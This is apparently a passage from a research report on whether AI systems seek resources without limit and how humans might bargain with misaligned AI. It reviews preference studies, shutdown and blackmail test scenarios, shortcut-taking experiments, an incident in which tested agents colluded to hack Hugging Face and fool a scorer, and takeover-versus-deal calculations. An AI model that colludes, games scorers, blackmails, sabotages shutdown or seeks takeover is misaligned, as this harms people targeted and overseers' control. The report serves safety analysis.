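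The follow-up post also admits that the model leaves out how AI systems' motives might change when the systems reflect on them. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* raises a similar concern about changes after training. The fitness-seeking systems it considers, such as reward-seekers, try to do well only in ways that someone can check. It argues that their motives might begin as selfish and unambitious, then develop into coordinated, long-term misalignment as copies of a system share information. If so, even a perfect forecast of the goals that training produces could be out of date within months.

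### Characters instead of drives

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a paper by researchers at Anthropic, gives pretraining a larger role. It compares a language model to an author who can write many characters. In pretraining, the model learns to imitate real people, fictional characters and AI systems in stories. Later training selects and refines one character, the assistant, and most of what the system does follows from that character's traits.

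Kokotajlo's account begins much like the persona account, with a model that can play any role and then settles into one. The two differ on what happens during long training on difficult tasks. In Kokotajlo's account, this training gradually replaces the assistant's character with new drives. In the persona account, the model in effect infers what sort of character would behave as the training examples do, and the assistant becomes more like that character. If training rewards a system for grabbing processors that another team needs, the system might become ruthless and take on the other traits that ruthless people tend to have.

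Marks and colleagues therefore expect dangerous behaviour to come from familiar traits such as ambition, megalomania, paranoia or resentment, rather than from alien drives. In one respect, this makes an unlimited appetite for resources less likely, because ambitious people usually want something limited, such as a better job or a bigger company.

However, some characters in stories do want everything. Marks and colleagues started a Claude model's private reasoning with a line about not revealing its secret goal, and the model completed the sentence by writing that the goal was making paperclips. An AI that turns the world into paperclips is a standard example in writing about AI risk, and they find it extremely implausible that anything in Claude's later training rewarded that goal. The model seems to have picked it up from text about AI in its earlier training. An AI system could therefore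 come to want all the matter in the universe because many writers have predicted that AI systems would.

Dario Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) uses this research to criticise the usual argument for power-seeking. As Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, describes it, the argument is that an AI system trained on many different tasks would learn that gaining power helps with nearly all of them. It would generalise this lesson, and then either have an inherent tendency to seek power or reason about each new task in a way that predictably leads it to seek power as a means. It would treat the real world as one more task and seek power there too, at the expense of humans.

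Amodei objects that this treats a vague argument about incentives as a proof. One of its hidden assumptions is that an AI system must be obsessed with a single, narrow goal and pursue it by whatever means work best. He writes that Anthropic's researchers have found models to be "vastly more psychologically complex" than that. Models inherit many humanlike motives from pretraining. Later training can also teach them how to carry out a task, so they don't have to work out their methods from the goal alone. If he is right about this last point, developers could teach a system principles about how to get resources along with the desire to get them.

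The objection works well against the claim that training will inevitably produce power-seeking, and against the step from Agent-4 to Agent-5, where a single-minded system replaces a muddled one. It works less well against Kokotajlo's account of Agent-3, because he, Larsen and Lifland all gave at least 80% probability to an if-else mixture of goals and so were not assuming a single overriding goal. A desire for resources could also matter a great deal as one motive among many, if the others rarely conflicted with it.

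Amodei accepts a more moderate version of the worry, which is that AI systems develop many strange behaviours and some of these will be persistent, coherent and destructive. A system might copy rebellious AIs from science fiction, take a moral idea to an extreme, or conclude that it is playing a video game in which it must defeat everyone else. He says none of these is exactly power-seeking. A system might also have a power-hungry personality, like a person who enjoys the idea of being an evil mastermind more than anything the scheme would achieve. He therefore regards misalignment as a real risk, but does not think first principles show that it is inevitable or even probable.

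This makes it easier to imagine a catastrophe but harder to predict how space would be divided. An AI that attacked people because it thought it was in a game might have no reason to take over Mars or another galaxy.

The persona theory may also become less accurate as training methods change. Marks and colleagues point out that programs have learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level through practice alone, with no human examples and so no characters to draw on. The more this kind of training shapes a language model, the more easily the model could develop goals that do not belong to any character. Marks and colleagues did not notice the theory getting worse at predicting behaviour during 2025, when companies greatly increased the amount of later training. Anthropic's *persona selection model*, a shorter account of the theory, predicts that this increase will continue.

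Another reader of the goals forecast expected that a system would exploit most errors in its reward if more than about 90% of the computing power used in training went into rewarding results, which would favour reward-seeking and proxy goals. Agent-3 is trained this way, so Kokotajlo and Anthropic's researchers could both be right about different systems.

### Telling the explanations apart

Suppose that an AI system has finished its task and its developers offer it spare processors that it can't use for anything they have asked it to do. The explanations predict different responses:

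| Explanation | Why the system gathers resources | Does it take the spare processors? | What would make it gather more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resources have become an end | It wants them for their own sake | Yes | More training on tasks where resources helped |
| Reward-seeking | They raise its score | Only if that would raise its score | Graders who overlook how it got them |
| Scheming | They serve a hidden long-term goal | Probably not, if it suspects a test | A better chance of getting away with it |
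| Persona | They suit its character | Depends on the character | Examples that suggest an ambitious or greedy character |

A single refusal would not reveal much, because a contented assistant and a cautious schemer would both refuse. Developers would learn more by changing the training and observing how the behaviour changed. If Kokotajlo's mechanism is right, a system should collect more unneeded processors the longer it trains on tasks that reward collecting them, and fewer if its developers add tasks that penalise waste. The persona theory predicts that changing what the model reads would also change its behaviour. Marks and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Tice and co-authors, who found that adding descriptions of badly behaved AI to the pretraining text made the finished assistant behave worse, and that adding descriptions of well-behaved AI made it behave better. This supports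 the idea that models learn how to behave from what they read about AI, but it does not show that the effect would survive much heavier training on tasks.

Researchers could also try to reconstruct the constitution that a model implicitly follows. *from personas to intentions towards a science of motivations* suggests doing this from the model's behaviour, its explanations and traces of its internal processing. If the reconstructed rules included "get more processors" with no mention of a task or a user, this would be evidence that acquiring processors had become an end in itself. The internal traces would matter most, since a scheming model would control its behaviour and its explanations. Researchers would still have to extrapolate from acquiring processors in a data centre to acquiring matter around other stars.

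## What tests and incidents show about the aims of current AI systems

Current AI systems sometimes take processors, passwords or money that nobody has given them. A forecaster needs to know why they do it and when they would stop.

Suppose an AI agent has to train a model by midnight, but its account gives it too few processors, so it submits the job through a colleague's account. It has broken a rule to get resources. But if the job needed eight processors and the agent took eight, nothing suggests that it wanted more. This is task-bound resource-seeking, in which the agent seeks only what its task requires and stops when the task ends or the resource turns out not to help. Open-ended resource-seeking would continue after that point. Almost any capable agent will look for resources that its task needs, so this behavior is not evidence that it wants resources without limit. An AI system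 would want other galaxies only if its resource-seeking were open-ended, or if it had a task that could use unlimited resources, such as calculating digits of pi.

Each of the four claims needs its own kind of evidence, and each is easy to confuse with something weaker:

| Claim | Evidence for it | Similar behaviour that is not evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The agent pursues long-run outcomes | It sacrifices its present task to affect what happens long afterwards | It resists shutdown because it hasn't finished the task |
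| More resources always serve it | It keeps acquiring a resource after it has more than it can use | It takes what the task requires and stops |
| Distant and late resources count like near ones | It gives up a resource now for a slightly larger one far away or much later | It waits an hour for a faster computer |
| No principle stops it | It takes something useful while knowing that it may not | It takes something because its instructions were unclear |

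### What models say they prefer

The most direct way to study a model's preferences is to ask about them. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as the model receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They showed 23 language models two descriptions at a time, asked each model which it would prefer, and repeated the questions with the descriptions in the opposite order. They then looked for a set of utilities that would explain each model's choices.

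If a model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, it has no consistent ranking, and no such utilities fit its answers. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of the sampled triples formed a loop like this. Utilities also predicted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time.

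This suggests that the larger a model is, the more its answers resemble those of the ideal agent in the expected utility formula. But an agent with perfectly consistent preferences might want very little, so whether the four claims hold depends on what the agent values and how much.

For quantities, Mazeika and colleagues found that the utility of *N* units of something often closely followed the curve

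U(*N*) = *a* × ln(*N*) + *b*

where *a* and *b* depend on the thing in question. On this curve, going from one unit to two is worth as much as going from a million to two million. An agent with these preferences would be indifferent between a certain 10 units and a coin toss between 1 unit and 100, although the coin toss gives about 50 units on average. It would always like more, but it would be far more cautious than the version of Agent-4 in Steven Veld's variation on *AI 2027*, which has nearly linear preferences. However, the units were things like human lives in different countries and the wellbeing of particular people. A model might value other people's lives in this way and have no preference at all about how many processors it controls.

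The same researchers also asked models to choose between $1,000 now and a different sum after a delay of between one month and five years. They left out models whose answers formed no consistent pattern. Among the rest, larger models' answers tended to fit hyperbolic discounting more closely, meaning that each further year of waiting matters less than the one before. Suppose an agent values money five years away at half its present worth. If it discounts hyperbolically, it values money a thousand years away at about a two-hundredth of its present worth, while an agent that halves the value every five years would value it at almost nothing. The hyperbolic agent would value resources 2.5 million years away, about the time light takes to arrive from Andromeda, at a 500,000th of their present worth. If it valued resources in proportion to their quantity, a galaxy with hundreds of billions of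 stars would still be well worth having.

Mazeika and colleagues see this as a sign that the models give considerable weight to the future. It is the only result here that bears directly on how much AI systems value resources they would receive later, but it comes from hypothetical questions about dollars over five years. Humans also discount hyperbolically, so the models may have learned the pattern from human writing.

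The researchers also rated how much power each event would give an AI. Most models moderately favoured events that would give them power without force, and this preference did not change with the models' ability. More capable models tended to dislike gaining power through force, with a few exceptions. Larger models were less willing to accept large changes to their own future preferences, as Bostrom's argument about protecting one's goals would predict. Mazeika and colleagues say this does not show that current models actively resist such changes.

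These are all stated preferences, which, as Kokotajlo points out, can differ from the goals that guide behaviour. A model may use someone else's password when its own doesn't work, even if its answers express a dislike of force.

### Tests that tell the model a story

Other researchers describe a situation and look at what the model proposes to do. *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (2025) introduces InstrumentalEval, a set of 76 written scenarios about evading shutdown, hacking, self-replication, hiding unwanted behaviour, pretending to be aligned, and deception. The model being tested only writes about what it would do, and another AI model judges whether each answer shows the behaviour.

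The results depend heavily on the wording of the prompt. Hoscilowicz (2026), in *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, added one of two short endings to each scenario. The first told the model to put finishing its objective first and to keep control of the resources it needed. The second told it to be transparent and accept being overridden, and forbade deception, copying itself and resisting shutdown. The judge found instrumental behaviour in 82% of the answers from Qwen3-30B Instruct, an openly available Chinese model, with the first ending and in 3% with the second.

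If a few words can nearly switch off a drive, it is not much like Agent-4's. But the endings more or less tell the model what to do, so the experiment mostly measures obedience. The results are some evidence that an explicit rule can restrain these models, at least in what they write. Hoscilowicz warns against inferring hidden drives or intentions from such answers, because several incompatible accounts of what happens inside the model could explain them.

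Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, used the same scenarios to ask whether training on tasks makes the behaviour more common. They tested 16 saved versions of OLMo-3-7B-Think, a small open model, from successive points in its later training:

| Point in training | Answers judged instrumental |
|---|---|
| After learning from example answers | 25% |
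| After learning from pairs of better and worse answers | 38% |
| Step 200 of reinforcement learning on problems that software can check | 46% |
| Final version | 12% |

The final fall is evidence against the view that more reinforcement learning always increases instrumental behaviour. The rate for a larger model in the same family also fell, from 36% after training on example answers to 22% at the end. Alparslan and colleagues found that menacing language in some scenarios could not explain the pattern, but that the choice of judge mattered. A second AI judge agreed with the first on only 55% of the answers at the peak, compared with 88% for the final version, so the peak is quite uncertain.

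The training is also very unlike Agent-3's. In Kokotajlo's account, AIs develop a habit of gathering resources by working on long tasks where resources help. A small model trained on problems with checkable answers may have had few chances to learn it.

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) used longer stories and gave the models tools. Each model worked as an email assistant at a fictional company and might learn that the company planned to replace it. According to *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026), some of these models resorted to extortion or leaked information, while others refused. Their behaviour also changed when the experimenters influenced whether the models thought they were being tested.

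This makes the results hard to interpret. A model that finds both a threat to replace it and compromising information about an executive in the same inbox may treat the situation as a story and act out the obvious next scene, or it may recognise a safety test and behave well. Either way, its behaviour reveals little about what it would do in an ordinary office. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues describe a similar difficulty with earlier experiments in which models sabotaged their own shutdown while solving simple maths problems. A later analysis found that unclear instructions could explain much of the sabotage.

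Newer models no longer seem to misbehave in these scenarios. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026), a paper on getting models to reason about ethics, repeated Anthropic's blackmail scenario and another about corporate espionage. Every model refused to commit espionage. In the blackmail scenario, the models either refused or ran out of space while apparently moving towards a refusal. These results could mean that the models have better principles, or that they now recognise two widely published tests. The paper calls for harder and less public scenarios.

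### Ordinary work with a forbidden shortcut

Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues tried to avoid these problems by giving agents mundane computer work. In one task, an agent has to submit a training job before a deadline. It can request priority through the official system or use a more privileged account that isn't assigned to it. In another, it can cover a budget shortfall by taking credits from another team without the finance department's approval. Other tasks tempt it to disable a shutdown control or leave hidden notes for its future sessions. The prompt doesn't urge the agent to take these shortcuts, and the agent has to discover them in the files and tools around it.

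The researchers tested ten models on seven tasks, each in eight versions, and ran every combination three times, for a total of 1,680 runs. The agents took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1%. Two of Google's Gemini models accounted for about two-thirds of these cases, taking the shortcut in roughly 17% of their runs, while the other eight models averaged about 2%. If the behaviour followed simply from being capable and having a goal, it would probably be spread more evenly across the models.

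The versions differed in one feature at a time. Telling the agent that success was critical made little difference. Blocking the official route had the largest effect, raising the rate of taking the shortcut by 15.7 percentage points above the standard version, or about 33 more cases in 210 runs. Even with no permitted way to finish, most agents did not take the shortcut, but a minority followed the rule only when they could finish the task without breaking it.

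This is good evidence about the claim that no principle stops the agent, because the rules were clear and the shortcut was useful. It is weaker evidence about whether agents want unlimited resources. In one version the shortcut was permitted but did not help with the task, and in another it was permitted and useful. Comparing these versions can show whether agents take resources because they help or whenever they can, which is close to the distinction between task-bound and open-ended resource-seeking. But taking one unneeded transfer of credits would not show that an agent wanted all the credits available.

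### Steady aims or inconsistent mistakes

An AI system that does something wrong may be pursuing a wrong goal, or it may just be making a mess. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure the difference by giving models the same problem at least 30 times. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time has a consistent error, or bias. If its answers are scattered, its error comes partly from variance. The two add up:

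Error = Bias² + Variance

The researchers define incoherence as variance divided by total error. It is 0 if the model always errs in the same way, and 1 if its errors have no consistent direction.

Researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, two of OpenAI's smaller reasoning models and the Qwen3 family on science questions, general knowledge, programming and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more incoherent their errors became. This held even when the researchers compared longer and shorter attempts at the same problem. Sonnet 4's responses to questions about being disconnected differed almost every time, so they showed no settled attitude to its own survival.

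Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors than smaller ones on easy questions. On the hardest questions, their errors were more scattered, though this trend was less clear. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate a program that searches for the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks grew, their ability to identify the right target improved faster than their ability to pursue it consistently. The researchers conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a bad goal.

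This would count against scenarios in which an AI carries out a plan over several years, but the measure has limits. If a model's total error falls from 40 to 10 while its variance falls from 20 to 8, its incoherence rises from 50% to 80%, even though its bias and variance have both fallen. Wrong answers to chemistry questions are also different from goals. Measuring bias requires knowing the right answer, and there is no agreed right answer to how much of the universe a system should want. Hägele and colleagues add that their tasks had well-chosen targets, and they worry that where training rewards the wrong thing, consistent errors could come to dominate as models improve.

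### What the Hugging Face attackers wanted

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks that each agent was supposed to do alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and roughly 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 95% of the agents were copies of a research model that OpenAI called highly persistent and did not intend to release. Nearly all the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

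Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behaviour. They had about 1,300 transcripts, including the reasoning the agents wrote down as they worked. Their findings appear in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

Most of the agents that began looking for a way to cheat had an impossible task. They had to break into a program through one particular flaw that didn't allow it. They soon worked out the secret code that would prove success. OpenAI's scorer didn't check transcripts for how the agents got the code, and according to METR, they could have submitted it and received full marks. But the agents thought an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject a code obtained in the wrong way, so they spent days trying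 to fool it. They attacked Hugging Face largely because they hoped to find clues there about how the scorer worked.

METR used AI to classify the reasons expressed by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several:

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
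| A broader interest in shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Restarting the program they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

For about 60%, the main motive was to understand or reach the scorer, and for about 30% it was to find solutions or other agents' records. METR did not have time to check these classifications in detail, and it warns that the AI doing the analysis tended to adopt the agents' point of view. The agents may also have had reasons they did not write down.

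The agents' interest in infrastructure and credentials is the closest match to the resource-seeking in *AI 2027*. Many agents had no clear idea how access to Hugging Face would help them and hoped to find something useful. But at least one of the main organisers seems to have lost interest when it found no link between Hugging Face and the test. Its run ended soon afterwards, so this may have been a coincidence. Two days after the attack began, some agents gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own systems. METR doesn't know what they used it for, if anything. If they took it with no use in mind, that would be weak evidence for open-ended resource-seeking.

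The agents also worked toward results beyond their own tasks. Some left tools running after they had finished, to collect information for other agents. Others agreed to experiments that would probably ruin their own chances, and a few accepted what another agent called "permadeath". This resembles Agent-4, whose individual copies do not mind being shut down as long as the collective continues. But there are simpler explanations. Some of the volunteers thought they had already failed, and an OpenAI researcher told METR that the agents had been trained to cooperate in certain cases. The agents were also pursuing a fairly modest goal, better scores for other agents within the next few days.

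The agents' principles had a small effect. Many agents recognised that Hugging Face was outside their task. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." At least one refused to take part. Another asked the group whether it could email the owner of a private dataset to request access, and a fellow agent objected that this would be social engineering (manipulating people to get into a system). The agents apparently never sent the email, but they continued hacking. This is a real example of Carlsmith's warning that a system with many routes to its goal may find one that its inhibitions do not cover. Across all the transcripts, METR found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried.

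### Early convergence or a task pursued too far

One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot that might be the last. A reader replied that the explanation might be simpler, and that the system was trying very hard to complete its task and communicating, hiding information and influencing the evaluator helped it do so.

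The reader's explanation is compatible with instrumental convergence, since it treats these behaviours as means to an end. For a forecaster, the important disagreement is over whether the agents still sought access and credentials once these no longer served the task.

Hundreds of agents with different tasks came to want much the same things, and some tried to build up general capabilities for the group. This can be read as evidence for instrumental convergence, but the thesis is about agents with very different terminal goals. These agents' goals were fairly similar, since they were all trying to pass the same scorer. Because the agents were also similar and under the same pressure, one would expect them to look for similar help.

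The evidence that the agents were pursuing a task too far is stronger. They usually began looking for ways to cheat when given an impossible task, just as agents in Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues' experiment were most likely to take a shortcut when the official route was blocked. Almost every agent in METR's sample was thinking about the scorer. When agents tried to falsify their records, they were trying to fool an automated scorer, and there was very little sign that they planned to deceive people about their goals.

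It is harder to say whether the agents wanted to complete the task or get a high score. Their strong interest in fooling the scorer suggests they wanted the score, but an agent that believes a task cannot be done properly may see cheating as the only way to succeed. A researcher could test this by telling agents that their score was already final and seeing whether they kept working. The researcher could also give them full marks early, leave their tools on, and see whether they kept collecting credentials. An agent that stopped would have been seeking resources only for the task or the score.

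METR could not run such tests on the main model because OpenAI had deactivated it after the attack. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved in serious incidents and study their training data. METR has documented 44 cases in which large developers' agents did things their users didn't want, escaped from a test or made up results. These cases show a recurring problem, but agents can fake results and steal passwords for quite different reasons, so the total is weak evidence about the agents' aims.

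### The claims that remain untested

Researchers have tested the claim about principles more thoroughly than the others. Current models have something like principles, since explicit rules usually restrain them, but they can break those rules when the task is otherwise impossible or when other agents are already breaking them. Nobody has tested whether these principles would hold for a system that could take control of a country at little risk, let alone an unowned, uninhabited planet.

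There is only weak evidence that current AI systems have goals about long-run outcomes. The Hugging Face agents tried to affect events that would happen a few days after their runs ended, and some models express stable preferences about money five years away. Neither finding shows that a system would give up its present work for something that might happen in a century.

The strong version of the claim about resources, which requires linear preferences, remains untested. The curves in *Utility Engineering* are some evidence against it, but they describe stated preferences about other things. A proper test would give an agent more processors than it could use, then keep offering more at a small cost for long enough to see whether the agent stopped accepting them.

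The claim about distance is also untested and would be much harder to test. Researchers could ask a model to choose between one nearby star and ten in another galaxy, but the model wouldn't actually be giving up a star, and its answer might change if they added a sentence to the question.

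## How the appetite for resources changes bargains and takeovers

Researchers have not measured how many resources AI systems want, so forecasters have to guess. The guess matters most when AI systems that care about the long run must choose between making a deal and attempting a takeover. Systems that want little can be satisfied with a very small share of resources, but a large enough appetite can rule out any deal.

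### The smallest share worth accepting

Suppose that a group of AI systems has a probability *p* of taking over. Success would give the group all the resources within reach, and failure would give it nothing. Humans offer it a certain share *s* instead. If u(0) = 0, the group does at least as well by accepting when

u(*s*) ≥ *p* × u(1)

In Steven Veld's scenario, Agent-4 and Deep-2 put their chance of takeover at 10% before they negotiate with Elara-3. Veld did not work out what share they should accept. The calculations here are this report's own and take only the 10% and the final shares from his story.

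| The AI systems' preferences | Least acceptable share at a 10% chance of takeover | At 50% | At 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 10% | 50% | 90% |
| Square root of the share | 1% | 25% | 81% |
| Satiable, with enough at 0.1% of space | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.09% |

AI systems with a 10% chance of taking over accept any share of resources above 10% if they value resources linearly. If they value the square root of their share, they accept anything above 1%, because the square root of 0.01 is 0.1. If a share *k* would fully satisfy them, and smaller shares are worth proportionally less, they accept anything above 0.1*k*.

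Some of the preferences that Mazeika and colleagues measured in language models rose even more slowly, with the logarithm of the quantity. If AI systems valued stars in roughly this way and 100 billion billion stars were within reach, they would settle for about 100 stars if their chance of takeover were 10%, but would want ten billion if it were 50%.

### Why the human side accepts so little

In Veld's deal, humans keep 25% of space. If the AI systems' estimate is right, humans could instead fight and have a 90% chance of keeping everything. Suppose their utility is *x*ᵃ, where *x* is their share and a smaller *a* means more caution. They would accept the deal only if 0.25ᵃ is at least 0.9, which requires extreme caution, with *a* at most about 0.076. At that value, 1% of space is worth about 70% as much to them as all of it. If their utility were the square root of their share, they would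 insist on keeping at least 81%.

The deal makes more sense if war itself is terrible. Suppose that all of space is worth 1 to humans and that the deaths and destruction of a war would subtract 0.4. Fighting is then worth 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5. Humans with *a* = 0.5 value 25% of space at √0.25, which is also 0.5, so they would just about accept. Veld attributes Elara-3's concessions to both its caution and its aversion to war. On these numbers, aversion to war has to be the main reason.

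Even then, humans gain nothing from the deal compared with fighting, while Agent-4 and Deep-2 get 75% when they would have accepted anything above 10%. A tougher negotiator than Elara-3 could have kept far more. If 0.1% of space had been enough for the two systems, they would have had no reason to ask for more.

If both sides have linear preferences and war costs nothing, no deal benefits both. To be better off than if they fought, the AI systems need more than 10% of the resources and humans need more than 90%, which adds up to more than 100%.

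### A favourite place, or a hurry

Some AI systems might care mostly about one place. Suppose Agent-4 and Deep-2 wanted only the Earth's land and valued each additional square kilometre equally. A 10% chance of getting all of it would then be worth as much to them as a guaranteed 10%, or about 15 million square kilometres, which is slightly more than Antarctica. Humans would have to give up land they cared about to make a deal, and an offer of three quarters of space would be worthless to these systems. A system that cared mostly about Mercury would be far easier to satisfy, because humans could give it the whole planet and lose little.

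An impatient system would also care about when it received resources. If it valued them 10% less for each year it waited, a planet in 30 years would be worth only about 4% as much to it as a planet today. A takeover might not give it other planets any sooner, but could give it the world's computers at once. Veld's treaty would suit such a system badly, because the treaty begins by shutting down most AI computing power and gives the AI systems their share of space only decades later. Humans could make the system a better offer by giving it computing time now.

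### How a deal can fail

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein starts from a model that political scientists use to explain wars. War destroys resources that both sides could have used, so there is usually some way of dividing them that both would prefer to fighting. They may still fight if they disagree about who would win, or if they can't trust each other to keep an agreement.

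Suppose both sides have linear preferences and each would lose 5% of the total in a war. AI systems with a 10% chance of winning would accept anything above 5%, and humans would give up as much as 15%. If the AI systems believed their chance was 30%, while humans still put it at 10%, the AI systems would demand at least 25% and there would be no deal. Goldstein thinks such disagreements are especially likely between humans and AI systems, because the abilities of AI systems are hard to measure, the weapons would be new, and the two sides might analyse the same information very differently.

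The same mistake matters less if the AI systems want little. Ignoring the damage from war, if the systems were satisfied with 0.1% of space, the mistake would raise the minimum share they would accept from 0.01% to 0.03%, which humans could easily give up. This helps only if humans know that the systems want so little. An AI system that wanted everything would have a reason to pretend to want little.

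Changes in power create a second problem. If AI systems have a 10% chance of winning this year and will have a 60% chance next year, a linear system that accepts 10% of the resources now will want 60% then. Humans who foresee this might attack at once. In Veld's story, the United States is the side gaining strength, so Agent-4 and Deep-2 most need an enforcer.

Enemies can also limit a war by respecting something they have in common, such as borders, cities or the lives of civilians. Goldstein points out that AI systems may have none of these, and he suggests that humans could grant them territory. Veld's deal contains one obvious border, between the Earth and everything else, but it works only because the AI systems don't want what is on the human side.

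### One large treaty or many small trades

Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026) that current law pushes humans and AI systems towards a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by attacking, no matter what the other does, although both would be better off at peace. For example, a company whose AI system shares 40% of its goals will want to replace it with one that shares 80%. The first system therefore has a reason to resist, and its resistance gives humans more reason to shut it down. Threatening it with further punishment would do little to deter it, since it already expects to be switched off.

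A contract in which humans and AI systems promised not to destroy each other would not solve this. Salib and Goldstein observe that if either side broke it, nobody would be left to sue. A right not to be shut down has a similar weakness, because humans can't credibly promise to respect it as AI systems become more capable.

Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies can. Humans could then trade computing power for, say, a cure for a cancer. Courts can enforce a bargain of that size, and both sides gain from it. After enough trades, attacking would mean losing so much future business that peace would become the better choice for each side. Salib and Goldstein think this could continue even after AI systems became better than humans at every kind of work, because an AI system's time might be so valuable that it would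 still make sense to leave some jobs to people.

Whether an AI system would settle for trade depends on what it wants. A system that values each additional unit of resources equally, and has a 50% chance of taking over, would prefer trade only if it expected trade to bring it more than half of what a successful takeover would. Trade could bring that much if AI systems end up doing most of the world's work and keeping the proceeds, but humans would then own a small and probably shrinking part of the economy. A system with modest wants could get everything it needed from trade and leave most of the world's wealth with people.

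### Paying an AI system not to rebel

In *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), the research organisation Forethought proposes that AI companies limit their systems' appetite for resources by training them to value each extra dollar or processor less than the last. If such a system turned out to have the wrong goals, its developers could pay it to cooperate.

A linear system with a 50% chance of taking over the universe would want more than half the universe in exchange for giving up that chance. Forethought sees three difficulties with such an offer. It would give away a ruinous amount, it would make the system powerful enough to seize the rest, and the system might not believe it. The system would also want a lot in return for small favours. If doing a piece of safety research lowered its chance of takeover from 50% to 49%, it would need almost 2% of the universe to make up for the loss.

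The preferences that Forethought recommends have the form

u(*w*) = 1 − e^(−*αw*)

where *w* is the system's wealth in dollars and *α* sets how cautious it is. Utility can never rise above 1, however much the system gets. If *α* is 0.01, $394 already provides about 98% of the utility of owning the universe.

Suppose that this system has a 50% chance of a successful rebellion and thinks its developers have only a 51% chance of keeping their word. It would still cooperate for about $394. If it discounts future payments by 10% a year, a wage of about 10 cents a day would be enough. A system with an *α* 10,000 times smaller would cost about $3.94 million, or $1,000 a day, which could still be cheap for the work of a superintelligent system.

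The price rises steeply as the developers' credibility falls towards the system's chance of takeover, and if it falls below that chance, no sum is enough. More generally, if *q* is the probability that the developers pay, the earlier rule becomes

*q* × u(*s*) ≥ *p* × u(1)

With *p* at 10% and *q* at 50%, a linear system's minimum doubles from 10% to 20% of space. The minimum for a system that values the square root of its share rises from 1% to 4%.

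Forethought's example system cares more about how credible an offer is than how large it is, so a rival would find it hard to bribe. If it thinks its developers have a 51% chance of paying $394 and a rebel AI has a 50% chance of delivering the universe, it stays with its developers. In Veld's scenario, Agent-4's first ally is DeepCent's AI. A DeepCent system with these preferences would have joined only if it thought Agent-4's plan was more likely to succeed than its own company was to keep its promises.

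Developers could also make a system too cautious. A system with a strong preference for certainty might steal $10 with a 99% chance of success instead of waiting for a 51% chance of $394, though a system with *α* at 0.01 would wait.

### Who makes the promise, and to whom

AI companies are poorly placed to earn a system's trust because they control almost everything it sees, and they and their users will probably make many fake offers as tests. The system may also doubt that anyone will honour a promise after AI has transformed society. Forethought suggests that companies build a public record of real payments, set up teams to make deals, and fund trusts with a legal duty to carry out reasonable requests from AI systems. Promises of small payments are more credible because a system can see that its developers would lose little by keeping them.

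It is also unclear who the other party to a deal would be. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* asks whether a deal with one chat session would bind any other session of the same model. Forethought proposes paying every running copy. If copies care about one another, some of the money is wasted, but at 10 cents a day the waste is small.

Another obstacle is that a system hiding its aims would give itself away by bargaining. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* proposes that developers tell their systems to negotiate as if they were misaligned, even if they aren't. A system with hidden aims could then state its price without standing out. Developers could also make every offer in money and let the system pick from a list, so that it wouldn't have to reveal what it would buy.

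All these proposals are for systems that might lose a fight. Forethought accepts that an extremely powerful system could be so confident of winning that no promise would match what it expects to gain by fighting. It hopes that developers can first make deals with weaker systems and pay them to help align the stronger ones. In the scenarios that end with AIs or people dividing up space, the time for such deals is short. In *AI 2027*, Agent-5 could attempt a coup only months after Agent-4 first appears.

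### Wants that are cheap to satisfy

An AI system might already want something its developers could easily provide. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* compares such wants to hunger. Most people would lie or steal if they had no other way to eat, so stable societies try to make sure they have another way. Hunger doesn't make anyone a bad person, and people who have eaten can think about other things.

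The clearest example is an AI system that wants a high score. In a story by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, a system called Alex finds that it can raise its score by deceiving its developers. When they catch it, they lower its score, which teaches it to hide its deceptions better, and eventually it takes over to secure its rewards. In Redwood Research's version, the developers learn that Alex would not give up a guaranteed perfect score for any option with more than a 1% chance of a zero, so they give it a perfect score on every task unless they catch it undermining them. Alex doesn't mind whether they use the resulting update to the model, so they lose almost nothing by rewarding it.

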